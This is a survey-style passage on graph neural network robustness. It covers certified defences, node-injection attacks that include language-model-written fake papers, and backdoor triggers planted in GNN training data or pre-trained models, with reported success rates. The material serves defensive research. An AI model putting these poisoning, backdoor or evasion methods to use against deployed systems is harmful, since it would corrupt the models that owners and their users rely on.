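This is the medoid at a temperature $T$ near zero and the mean at a very high temperature. In the example with the planted value of 100, $T = 1$ gives 2.98. The version used in a graph neural network also uses the link weights.

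Geisler and colleagues proved that the soft medoid has a breakdown point of 0.5 at any finite temperature: as long as fewer than half of the inputs are planted, the attacker cannot move the result arbitrarily far. A simple case shows why. Put $c$ genuine inputs at zero and $m$ planted ones at a distance $p$. The weight of a planted input relative to a genuine one is then

$$\frac{s_{\text{planted}}}{s_{\text{genuine}}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{(c-m)\,p}{T}\Big)$$

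If $c$ is larger than $m$, this ratio shrinks exponentially with $p$ while the distance grows only linearly, so very distant inputs have almost no influence. If $m$ is larger, the planted inputs dominate.

A limited shift can still be large enough to change the predicted class, so the theorem doesn't certify any prediction. It also offers little protection to nodes with few links. A node with one neighbour has two genuine inputs, including itself, so two planted links make up half of its inputs. Nettack's usual budget of the degree plus two always gives the attacker a majority if all inputs are weighted equally. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined the soft medoid with graph diffusion, which uses random walks to give each node additional, weighted neighbours.

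They measured robustness mainly with randomized smoothing, which certifies a model's majority vote over many randomly altered copies of a graph. They summed the certified accuracies for one added link, two added links and so on. A total of 0.66 could mean, for example, 50% for one link and 16% for two.

| Cora-ML | Accuracy without attack (%) | Total certified for added links |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3 | 0.21 |
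| Low rank | 77.2 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard | 77.5 | 0.01 |
| RGCN | 79.3 | 0.12 |
| Diffusion and medoid | 72.4 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion and soft medoid, T = 1 | 82.3 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion and soft medoid, T = 0.5 | 79.5 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion and soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 77.0 | 0.66 |

The three older defences scored lower than an undefended GCN, although they were not designed for a vote over randomly altered graphs. Diffusion alone brought no improvement (0.20), so the gain comes from the soft medoid or the combination. At $T = 1$ the total more than doubled without loss of accuracy, and further gains lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

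The tests with actual attacks were less demanding. Geisler and colleagues transferred attacks to models that were already trained, and the soft medoid kept a higher accuracy than the other defences when the attacks changed many links. They tested it on three citation networks but not on heterophilic graphs, where a node's genuine neighbours may be too varied to have a meaningful centre. The soft medoid made models more robust to changed links but less robust to changed features. It also slowed training. On Cora-ML, one pass through the data took 211 milliseconds with diffusion and the soft medoid, compared with 7 milliseconds for a GCN with diffusion alone.

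## Certificates against changes made at prediction time, 2019–2023

From 2019, researchers developed proofs that certify individual predictions, which the soft medoid's breakdown point doesn't do. These proofs cover evasion attacks on a model trained on a clean graph, so they have to hold for many graphs but only one model. Some calculated bounds on the output of a particular type of network. Others used randomized smoothing and calculated how far an attacker could shift the majority vote.

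### Bounding a GCN's output when features change

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, considered an attacker who changes node features, such as which words a paper contains. The attacker can change up to $Q$ entries in total, at the target or at any node close enough to affect it, and up to $q$ entries per node. For a target of class $y^*$, the aim is to find the smallest lead over another class $y$ that any permitted feature matrix $\tilde{X}$ leaves:

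$$m(y^*,y) = \min_{\tilde{X}}\ \big(f(\tilde{X})_{y^*} - f(\tilde{X})_{y}\big)$$

If this lead is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Trying all the changes is impossible because a paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 possible words, and there are more than $10^{32}$ ways to change 12 of them.

The main obstacle is the step between layers that sets negative values to zero. Zügner and Günnemann first calculate the lowest and highest values, $R$ and $S$, that each input $\hat{h}$ to this step can take within the budget. If $R$ and $S$ have the same sign, the step is linear over the whole range. Otherwise they allow the output $h$ to be any value in a triangle that contains the true outputs:

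$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge \hat{h}, \qquad h \le \frac{S(\hat{h}-R)}{S-R}$$

With $R=-1$ and $S=3$, an input of 1 has a true output of 1, but the relaxed problem allows anything from 1 to 1.5. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real one has, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the prediction is safe. If it is negative, an attack could exist, or the triangles could be too loose.

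The relaxed problem is a linear program that standard software can solve, but solving one for every node and pair of classes would be slow. Zügner and Günnemann instead use the dual program, in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. They compute a good solution from a formula, which takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. They also use the dual to construct a specific set of changes and test it on the real network. If the predicted class changes, this proves that the node is not robust. At every budget they tested, at most 30% of the nodes remained undecided.

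They also used the bound in training, adding a penalty whenever a labelled node's worst-case lead fell below the equivalent of a 90% predicted probability. For unlabelled nodes, whose predicted class may be wrong, the threshold was 60%. The table gives results for a GCN with one hidden layer and $Q=12$.

| | Training | Nodes certified (%) | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
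| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17 | 67 |
| | Robust | 76 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54 | 83 |
| | Robust | 91 | 83 |
| Pubmed | Ordinary | 15 | 86 |
| | Robust | 63 | 86 |

Robust training more than quadrupled the share of certified nodes in Citeseer and Pubmed without reducing accuracy on unlabelled nodes. These shares include wrong predictions, so they are not certified accuracies. The robust model for Cora-ML classified about 85% of all nodes correctly, labelled ones included, so at least 6% of the nodes were certified for the wrong class.

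Homophily makes a node easier to certify. Almost all the Cora-ML nodes that could withstand 50 or more changes had the same predicted class as at least 80% of the nodes within two steps. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024), the newest refinement, describes a relaxation based on polyhedra that gives tighter bounds in less time. It too covers only changes to features.

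### An exact answer for some changes to links

When an attacker changes links, the matrix $\hat{A}$ itself changes, and a GCN multiplies by it in every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a different model. In their model, a neural network first computes class scores $H$ for each node from that node's features alone. The final scores of a node $t$ are a weighted average of all nodes' scores. The weights $\pi_t(v)$ come from personalised PageRank: they are the shares of time that a random walker spends at each node $v$ if it follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The target's lead is then

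$$\sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\big(H_{v,y^*} - H_{v,y}\big)$$

Changing links affects only the weights, so the attacker's task is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class. Let $r_v$ be the advantage of the wrong class at node $v$. The value of starting a walk at $v$ is

$$x_v = r_v + \alpha\cdot\big(\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } v \text{ links to}\big)$$

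Suppose $v$ links to two nodes with values of −2 and −4, which average −3. Adding a link to a node with a value of −1 would help the attacker, as would deleting the link to the node with −4. The algorithm calculates all the values, selects the most useful changes at each node up to that node's budget, recalculates the values on the altered graph, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that this procedure finds the worst graph when the attacker has a budget for each node's outgoing links but none for the graph as a whole. For a given pair of classes, the same altered graph is the worst for every target, so one run per pair covers all nodes. The result is also exact, so each node gets either a certificate or a successful attack. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. For this case, they use a linear relaxation,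 which again leaves some nodes undecided. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) adapts the exact algorithm to attacks in which changing some links uses more of the budget than changing others.

In tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, many more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete links than when they could also add them. Reducing $\alpha$, which keeps the walker closer to its starting node, made more nodes robust and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training on the worst-case lead increased the share of certified nodes by about 13% against an attacker who could delete all but one of a node's links but couldn't touch a set of protected links that kept the graph connected. It also raised the classification score on the clean Citeseer graph from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function. The proof requires the final scores to be linear in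 PageRank, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN.

### A majority vote over random graphs

Randomized smoothing works with any model. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) make many random copies of the graph. For each pair of nodes in a copy, they keep the original status (linked or not linked) with probability $\beta$ and flip it otherwise. The model classifies the target in every copy, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction. An attacker who changes a few links changes the distribution of the copies only slightly.

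Take a problem with two classes, $\beta=0.8$, and a class that wins in 90% of the copies. The attacker changes one entry. All other entries have the same distribution as before, so only the changed one matters:

| State of the entry in a random copy | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| As in the clean graph | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| As in the attacked graph | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Nothing is known about the model except that the class wins 90% of the clean copies. The worst case is that its wins are concentrated in the copies that become rare after the attack. It would then win all the copies in the first row, which account for 0.8 of its 0.9. The remaining 0.1 must come from the second row, whose copies become four times as frequent. After the attack, the class still wins at least

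$$0.2 + 0.1\times 4 = 0.6$$

of the copies. This is a majority, so no single change can alter the prediction. If the class had won only 85% of the clean copies, the bound would be $0.2+0.05\times 4=0.4$, too low for a certificate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, confirms that filling the groups in this order gives the true minimum.

A prediction's certified radius is the number of changes it can provably withstand. At $\beta=0.8$, a radius of 1 requires a majority of more than 87.5%, a radius of 2 requires 96.9%, and a radius of 3 requires 99.2%. Wang and colleagues proved that no one can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any larger number of changes, some model with the same shares would change its prediction or end in a tie.

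A smoothed GCN was tested on 100 papers in Cora, with 50,000 random copies and an attacker who could change only the target's own links. Its certified accuracy was 55% for 5 changes, 50% for 10 and 49% for 15. Without an attack, an ordinary GCN classifies about 81% of the papers in Cora correctly.

These figures look less impressive next to a model that ignores links. No change to the links can affect such a model, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy for any budget. Jin and colleagues trained one on Cora that reached 62.1%, although with a different selection of training papers. The smoothed GCN may also have learned little from the links, because Wang and colleagues used $\beta=0.7$, which connects each target to about 800 random papers per copy, while an average paper in Cora has four genuine links. At $\beta=0.5$ the copies contain no information about the original graph,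 and the certified accuracy no longer depends on the budget.

Their results for whole graphs have a similar weakness. On MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds in two classes, certified accuracy was 45% for 5 or 10 changes and 40% for 15. Always predicting the more common class would be correct for at least half of the compounds, whatever the attacker did.

### Different rates for adding and deleting links

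Almost all pairs of nodes in a real network are unlinked, so flipping every entry at the same rate creates far more false links than it deletes genuine ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculated that a flip rate of 1% would add nearly 79,000 false links to Cora-ML, or about 28 per node, when the average node has 6 genuine ones. A lower rate would preserve the graph but give almost no certificates, because the copies of the clean graph would hardly overlap with those of the attacked graph.

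Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for deleting existing links and a much smaller one for adding missing links. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.0001, for example, an average node in Cora-ML keeps 2.4 of its 6 links and gains about 0.3 false ones. The example again assumes that the classifier predicts the same class for 90% of the clean copies.

If the attacker adds a link, 60% of the copies of the attacked graph do not contain it. Apart from the rare false links, those copies have the same distribution as copies of the clean graph, so the class gets 90% of their votes. It therefore gets at least $0.6\times 0.9=0.54$ of all votes. With two added links, this lower bound falls to $0.36\times 0.9\approx 0.32$.

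Deletions are easier to withstand. If the attacker deletes three links, all three are already missing from 21.6% ($0.6^3$) of the copies of the clean graph. The other copies make up only 78.4%, so at least 11.6 percentage points of the class's 90% must come from copies without the three links. The class therefore wins at least 53.7% of those copies. Nearly all copies of the attacked graph also lack the three links, so the class keeps its majority. The same vote share thus certifies one addition or three deletions. Attacks such as Metattack mostly add links, so the larger radius covers the less common type of change.

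The calculation is also fast because Bojchevski and colleagues group the copies by how many of the attacked entries the noise has flipped. There is one more group than the number of changes, regardless of the size of the graph, whereas in earlier methods the number of groups grew with the square of the number of entries.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) smooths a model by only deleting links, and certifies only against added ones. It applies this to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same node. On the citation network ogbn-arxiv, the certified accuracy was 43.96% for up to ten added links. In a separate test without an attack, the smoothed model classified 65.2% of the papers correctly, compared with 65.1% for the unsmoothed one. Smoothing with equal flip rates,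 by contrast, made the model much less accurate on the clean Cora and Pubmed graphs.

The ten-link certificate requires deleting, on average, more than 93% of the links in each copy. All ten added links must be missing from more than half of the copies, so the probability $p$ of deleting a link must satisfy $p^{10}>0.5$, which gives $p>0.93$.

### One attacker, many predictions

All these methods certify one node at a time, as if the attacker could alter the graph differently for each target. But the attacker has to use the same altered graph against all of them. Suppose 100 nodes are so far apart that no change affects two of them, each has a certified radius of 1, and the attacker can make ten changes. No single node is certified against this attacker, who could use all ten changes on it. But flipping a prediction takes at least two changes, so the attacker can flip at most five. At least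 95 predictions will stay the same, although we can't tell in advance which ones.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) turns this reasoning into a general method. Because only nearby changes affect a graph neural network's prediction for each node, the method can combine individual certificates of any type into a limit on the total damage. In tests on several networks, the combined certificates were much stronger than the individual ones. They are useful against untargeted attacks, but the owner of a particular node still needs an individual certificate.

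### Attackers who control whole nodes

The owner of a social-media account can rewrite an entire profile, which would use up any budget that counts single features. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, allow the attacker to control a few nodes completely but not to change any links. In each random copy, they delete links with probability $p_d$ and hide all the features of a node with probability $p_a$. A hostile node can influence the target only if its features are visible and at least one path to the target remains. If there is a single path with $\ell$ links, the probability of this is

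$$\Delta = (1-p_d)^{\ell}\,(1-p_a)$$

With $p_d=0.5$ and $p_a=0.8$, a direct neighbour's features reach the target in 10% of the copies, and those of a node two links away in 5%. The target's own features are visible in 20%. In the worst case, every copy that a hostile node reaches switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by twice the share of copies reached, $\Delta$. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than $2\Delta$, which is 20 percentage points for a hostile neighbour, 10 for a node two links away and 40 for the target itself.

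The other smoothing methods treat the model as a black box. Scholten and colleagues use the fact that information travels along links, but they don't need to know the model's weights. They certified Cora-ML in 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. Removing unnecessary links from the graph beforehand made the certificates stronger, because fewer paths remained. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who can add links, because they could create any number of new paths.

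Hiding every feature of a node is excessive if the attacker can change only some of them. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) instead selects each node with probability $p$ and adds noise only to the features of the selected nodes. For $r$ hostile nodes, the chance that the selection misses at least one is $\Delta=1-p^r$. Scholten and colleagues assume that the attacker wins every noisy copy in which this happens. For the other copies, they convert the vote share $s$ of the winning class to $(s-\Delta)/(1-\Delta)$, apply any existing certificate, and multiply the resulting bound by $1-\Delta$.

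Suppose there is one hostile node, with $p=0.9$ and $s=0.95$. The converted share is $0.85/0.9\approx 0.944$. If the attacker changes one feature and the noise flips features with probability 0.2, the earlier calculation gives $0.2+0.144\times 4\approx 0.78$. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.70, which is still a majority. Adding noise to every node would give a higher bound of 0.80 for the same vote share, but the extra noise would usually lower that share.

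Scholten and colleagues compared the methods on Cora-ML with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour and had 80% accuracy without smoothing. The attacker could delete up to 40 words from one paper. Adding noise to all nodes preserved accuracy but gave weak certificates, while hiding whole nodes gave strong certificates but reduced accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing offered better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than either.

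### Sampling error and clean training data

A smoothing certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because researchers cannot calculate the exact vote shares. They estimate them from a sample of copies and use a cautious lower limit. If a class wins 9,000 of 10,000 copies, its true share is above about 89% with 99.9% confidence, which is enough for a radius of 1 in the first example. If it wins 180 of 200 copies, the limit is only about 82%, and the certificate fails. The confidence level applies to each node separately, so certifying all 2,708 papers in Cora at 99.9% could produce up to three invalid certificates on average. The bounds for GCNs and PageRank models do not have this uncertainty.

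The smoothing guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so an owner has to run the model on thousands of copies of the graph for every prediction to get it. Wang and colleagues' certificates for a paper's own links don't cover an attacker who rewires the paper's neighbours. Researchers developed certificates for fake nodes only later.

Clean training data matter more than a clean graph at prediction time. Suppose an attacker has already changed three links when the owner computes a certificate with a radius of 3. The original graph is then within three changes of the current one, so the model would have made the same prediction on it. But if the attacker changed the graph before training, the model's weights may be wrong, and the certificate only guarantees that the model will keep making the same mistake. Ruling this out requires a certificate against poisoning.

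### Using certified radii to find weak nodes

An attacker can calculate certificates too. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023), Wang, Pang and Dong used each node's certified radius $K$ to decide where to spend the budget. They multiplied the node's contribution to the attack's objective by

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{aK}}$$

With $a=1$, a node with a radius of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 and one with a radius of 3 gets 0.05, so the attack concentrates on nodes that may need only a few changes. The weights can be used with any attack that maximises a sum of errors over nodes. Wang, Pang and Dong added them to PGD, which attacks a trained model, and to two poisoning attacks, min-max and Metattack. For poisoning, they estimated the radii by training 20 models on noisy graphs. The budget was 20% of the links. BlogCatalog is a social network.

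| GCN accuracy after the attack (%) | Cora | Citeseer | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71 | 63 | 51 |
| PGD with weights | 66 | 60 | 46 |
| Min-max | 62 | 63 | 35 |
| Min-max with weights | 55 | 57 | 29 |
| Metattack | 68 | 61 | 31 |
| Metattack with weights | 62 | 52 | 24 |

The weights based on the radii lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 9 percentage points. Weights based on the number of links lowered it by only 1 to 3 points, and random weights made the attacks weaker. Favouring nodes with few links, which are easier to attack, might therefore explain some of the gain, but the radii also contain information about a node's weakness beyond its number of links.

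These results don't break a certificate, because the attacked model was an ordinary GCN without a majority vote. Wang, Pang and Dong also tried retraining the GCN on attacked graphs as a defence. In one test on Cora, this raised accuracy under the weighted attack from 73% to 76% but lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 84% to 73%.

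## Fake nodes and hidden triggers, 2020–2026

Most early attacks rewire links between existing nodes, which few real attackers can do. In a citation network, for example, an attacker can't edit the reference list of someone else's paper but can post a new paper that cites it. Researchers therefore turned to node injection, in which the attacker adds nodes and chooses their links and features without changing the rest of the graph. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) dates the shift towards fake nodes with freely optimised numerical features to the 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition.

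### Choosing links and features together

The budget limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many links each can have. The new nodes' features usually have to stay within the range of the original data. A typical attack first picks targets that have few links and that a surrogate model classifies with low confidence. It then connects the new nodes to these targets and uses the gradient to find the most harmful features.

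Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compared injection with rewiring. An attacker who could add a link between two nodes could instead inject a third node, link it to both and give it features with the same effect on the target. The attacker could then make those features more harmful. For a GCN without the non-linear step, Chen and colleagues proved that injection can do at least as much damage as rewiring with an equal or smaller budget. The comparison favours injection because it counts a new node as one change even when the node brings two links.

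The freedom to choose features also makes the fake nodes easier to detect. Suppose a model adds up each of two features, one per class, over a node and its neighbours, and picks the class with the larger total. Features range from −1 to 1. A target and its only neighbour both have the features (1, 0), so the correct class leads by 2. The most harmful fake node has the features (−1, 1) and lowers the lead by 2, so two of them flip the prediction. But their cosine similarity to the target is −0.71, and a defence that deletes links between nodes with a similarity of 0 or less disconnects both. Fake nodes with the features (0.1, 1) have a similarity of 0.10 and stay connected, but each lowers the lead by only 0.9, so the attacker needs three.

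Chen and colleagues build this compromise into the attack. With $V_{\text{new}}$ for the fake nodes, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{new}}}\cos\Big(\mathbf{x}_u,\ \sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. The added term rewards fake nodes that resemble their neighbours, and λ sets its weight. Chen and colleagues ran several attacks, with and without the term, against 38 defended and undefended models that were already trained. The table shows an older injection attack, TDGIA, and gives the accuracy of the best model in each group. The strengthened defences include layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector, and adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs.

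| Best accuracy (%) | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity defences, no attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| Similarity defences, TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
| Similarity defences, TDGIA with the term | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| Strengthened defences, TDGIA with the term | 79.5 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 63.6 |
| Model that ignores links | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

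In all four networks, adding the term to the attack makes every similarity defence perform worse than a model that ignores links. The best strengthened defences still perform much better than that model, but an owner would have to know in advance which one to pick. Against undefended models, the term makes the attack slightly weaker.

Attacks don't always reduce homophily. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the injected nodes were real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged. Homophily hardly changed, and no attacked graph had a lower value than the lowest in the training data, so a simple threshold would not have detected any of them.

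### Fake papers that people can read

Someone who attacks a citation network uploads text and doesn't know how the owner will convert it into numerical features. Lei and colleagues tested how well the attack works when each fake node needs actual text. They again attacked trained models. With features from GTR, a language model that turns a text into a dense vector, a GCN classified 87.2% of the test papers in Cora correctly. The best attack that set the fake nodes' features directly, without producing text, reduced this to 31.1%.

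Converting the harmful vectors back into text lost most of the effect. Few such vectors correspond to normal text, and the vectors of the recovered texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones. Adding the homophily term raised the similarity to 0.67, but accuracy fell only to 66% to 75%, and the texts were incoherent. Lei and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 to write papers that were off-topic, differed from their future neighbours or mixed several topics. These were readable but left accuracy at 81% to 86%.

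Their best method assumes that the owner records only which of 500 common words a paper contains. The attacker chooses a harmful set of words, and a language model writes a text that includes them and avoids the others. To get past a similarity defence, some of the words have to match the target's. If the target uses $k$ words, the fake paper $m$ words, and the cosine similarity has to exceed $c$, the number of words the attacker can take from other classes is at most

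$$b = \lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk}\rfloor$$

For $k = 20$ and $c = 0.12$, a fake paper with 5 of the listed words can use 3 from other classes, and one with 20 can use 17. Longer word lists therefore favour the attacker, but they are hard to turn into a short, sensible text. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best with about 50 words. With longer lists, the language model left out more and more of the words.

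With word features, the fake papers reduced accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%. When the owner used GTR vectors for the same papers, accuracy fell only to 78%. Changing the text representation is easy for the owner and prevented most of the accuracy loss.

An owner can also have a language model classify the papers directly. Given the text of a paper and some of its neighbours, the model classified 78.6% of the Cora papers correctly before the attack and 74.8% after. Without neighbours, it reached 67.9% on Cora, and on Pubmed it did as well as with them (89.8%). The owner can therefore fall back on classifying each paper by its own text, which injected nodes can't affect. However, the attack wasn't designed to mislead a language model, so the small losses are weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who expects one.

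### Certificates against injected nodes

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, adapted randomized smoothing to an attacker who adds up to $\rho$ nodes with any features and at most $\tau$ links each. Smoothing that only deletes links gives a certificate if all the new links are missing from enough of the random copies. Ten fake nodes with five links each have 50 links, and even if each link disappears with a probability of 0.9, all of them are missing from only 0.5% of the copies. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore delete whole nodes as well. With probabilities $p_n$ for nodes and $p_e$ for links, the share of copies in which all fake nodes are cut off is at least

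$$\big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

With both probabilities at 0.9, this is about 66%.

For ten fake nodes with up to five links each, they report a certified accuracy of 35%, and 55% for a variant that leaves out nodes isolated by the deletions. Two adaptations of older methods certified nothing. The deletions make the graph very sparse. At the rates in this example, a node that survives them keeps on average 1% of its genuine links, so the model relies on little more than the node's own features. The guarantee also depends on the limit of $\tau$ links, which the owner has to enforce somehow. It covers evasion and poisoning by new nodes, but not false labels on existing ones.

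In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied collective certification, which bounds the total damage one attacker can do, to fake nodes. Like Scholten and colleagues, they assume that a prediction changes in every copy that a hostile message reaches. A prediction whose winning class leads by 40 percentage points is therefore safe as long as messages arrive in fewer than 20% of the copies. If both deletion probabilities are 0.8, a message over one direct link arrives in 4% of copies. Five direct links raise this to 18.5% and six to 21.7%, so an attacker needs at least six to change such a prediction. Ignoring the much weaker messages over two steps, ten fake nodes with a total of 50 links could then change at most eight predictions.

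The full calculation includes those messages. Finding the attacker's best distribution of links exactly is NP-hard, so Lai, Pan and colleagues solve a relaxed linear program, which can only overestimate the damage. On Citeseer, with fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the share of predictions certified, whether right or wrong, rose from 0.0% to 81.2%, and the calculation took less than a minute. The certificate applies only to evasion and to networks that pass messages along links.

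### Backdoors

To plant and use a backdoor, an attacker needs access twice. During training, the attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes and links, the trigger, to some examples and labels them all with a chosen class. The other features of these examples point to various classes, so the trigger is the best clue to their labels, and training gives it a large weight. Ordinary examples don't contain the trigger and keep their usual predictions, so an owner who tests the model on clean data will notice little. Later, the attacker attaches the trigger to any example they want the model to put in the chosen class.

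Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, tested backdoor attacks on the classification of whole graphs. Each graph represented a Bitcoin transaction, a Twitter user or a researcher (COLLAB), along with the surrounding network. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs (about 49 for Twitter). In each poisoned graph, the attacker picked random nodes, equal to about 20% of the average number per graph, and replaced the links among them with a dense random pattern. The target class was "genuine" for Twitter users and "licit" for transactions. Success rates are for test graphs from the other classes.

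| Percentage of graphs | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean model | 73 | 71 | 78 |
| Accuracy, backdoored model | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| In target class: clean model, no trigger | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| In target class: clean model, with trigger | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| In target class: backdoored model, with trigger | 78 | 82 | 75 |

Twitter is the only dataset where the backdoor accounts for most of the result. In COLLAB, more than half of the increase over the baseline also occurs with a clean model, which the trigger merely confuses. The exact pattern hardly matters, since the attack still succeeded 81% of the time when each Twitter graph was given a new random pattern. The model had apparently learned to recognise this kind of unusually regular or dense structure rather than one particular subgraph.

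In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) instead assume an attacker who publishes a tampered pre-trained model, so there is no poisoning rate to compare. The attacker needs a sample of the data from the victim's task, usually 1%. A generator network designs a trigger for each graph, and the trigger replaces the part of the graph most similar to it. The attacker alternates between improving the generator so that graphs with triggers get internal vectors like those of the target class, and adjusting the model so that clean graphs keep their original vectors.

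The backdoor survived when the victim added a classifier and trained the whole system further. On the AIDS dataset of chemical compounds, tailored triggers succeeded 98.0% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while a simple fixed trigger succeeded 89.4% of the time and reduced it by 1.7 points. In node classification within one large network, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time on Bitcoin transactions, with a 0.9-point loss of accuracy, and 69.1% of the time on Facebook pages, with a 2.4-point loss.

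### Triggers that resemble their neighbours

Neither attack ensures that linked nodes are similar. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, showed how much this matters by adapting both attacks to node classification with poisoned training data. In ogbn-arxiv, with 2,400 poisoned nodes, deleting the 10% of links between the least similar nodes cut the success rate of Xi and colleagues' triggers from 94.8% to 1.4%.

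Their own attack, UGBA, also uses a generator, but adds a penalty whenever a link within the trigger, or the link that attaches it, joins two nodes whose similarity is below a threshold. To choose which nodes to poison, it clusters the node vectors from a GCN and picks typical nodes with few links, so that the model learns something different from each one and the false labels do little visible harm. A trigger has at most three nodes, such as three fake accounts linked to a user. The table averages the success rates over three types of graph neural network.

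| Attack success (%) | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned nodes* | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 34.9 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| – with pruning | 16.7 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Xi and colleagues | 90.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 75.0 |
| – with pruning | 17.6 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA | 97.0 | 92.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |
| – with pruning | 98.9 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 93.1 |

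The poisoned nodes make up 0.1% to 0.4% of each network. Only about a tenth of the nodes have labels, so the poisoned nodes' share of the labels is larger, roughly 4% in Cora and 1% in ogbn-arxiv. Without pruning, UGBA's backdoored models were at most 1.4 points less accurate on ordinary nodes than clean models. Discarding the labels of nodes with dissimilar links, in addition to pruning, didn't help. UGBA still succeeded against GNNGuard 99.9% of the time in Flickr and 96.9% in ogbn-arxiv. All these defences rely on the dissimilarity that the penalty removes.

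A defender can look for other oddities, such as a trigger node whose features are ten times as large as its neighbour's, which would pass a pruning test based on cosine similarity. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) counters this by training the generator against a detector trained to distinguish triggers from real nodes. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes triggers that, for some data, change only node features, which leaves no suspicious links to prune. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) starts from a small set of typical subgraphs, with the aim of making one backdoor work across different ways of training a model.

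Defences that don't depend on what a trigger looks like also have limits. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested a majority vote over copies of a graph, each of which keeps only a random sample of the node pairs. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certified guarantee holds only if more than half of the copies contain none of the trigger's pairs. With a 10% sample, a copy misses any given pair with a probability of 0.9. Since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, the guarantee covers at most six pairs, the number in a four-node trigger. The standard trigger for Twitter had 13 nodes and 78 pairs.

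The vote still reduced the success rate there by 39 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but it had almost no effect against triggers 50% larger. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) found that the same defence significantly lowered the accuracy of both clean and backdoored models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers false labels and altered links in the training data, but not added nodes, which UGBA uses.

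## Defences and attacks tested again, 2022–2026

Most early defences had not faced an adaptive attack when Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested them again in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences by method and picked seven, usually the most cited of their kind. These were the Jaccard filter, the low-rank filter, Pro-GNN, RGCN, GNNGuard, the soft median (a faster successor of the soft medoid) and GRAND. GRAND hides the features of random nodes during training and penalises the model if its predictions differ between the random versions.

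### Attacks built for each defence

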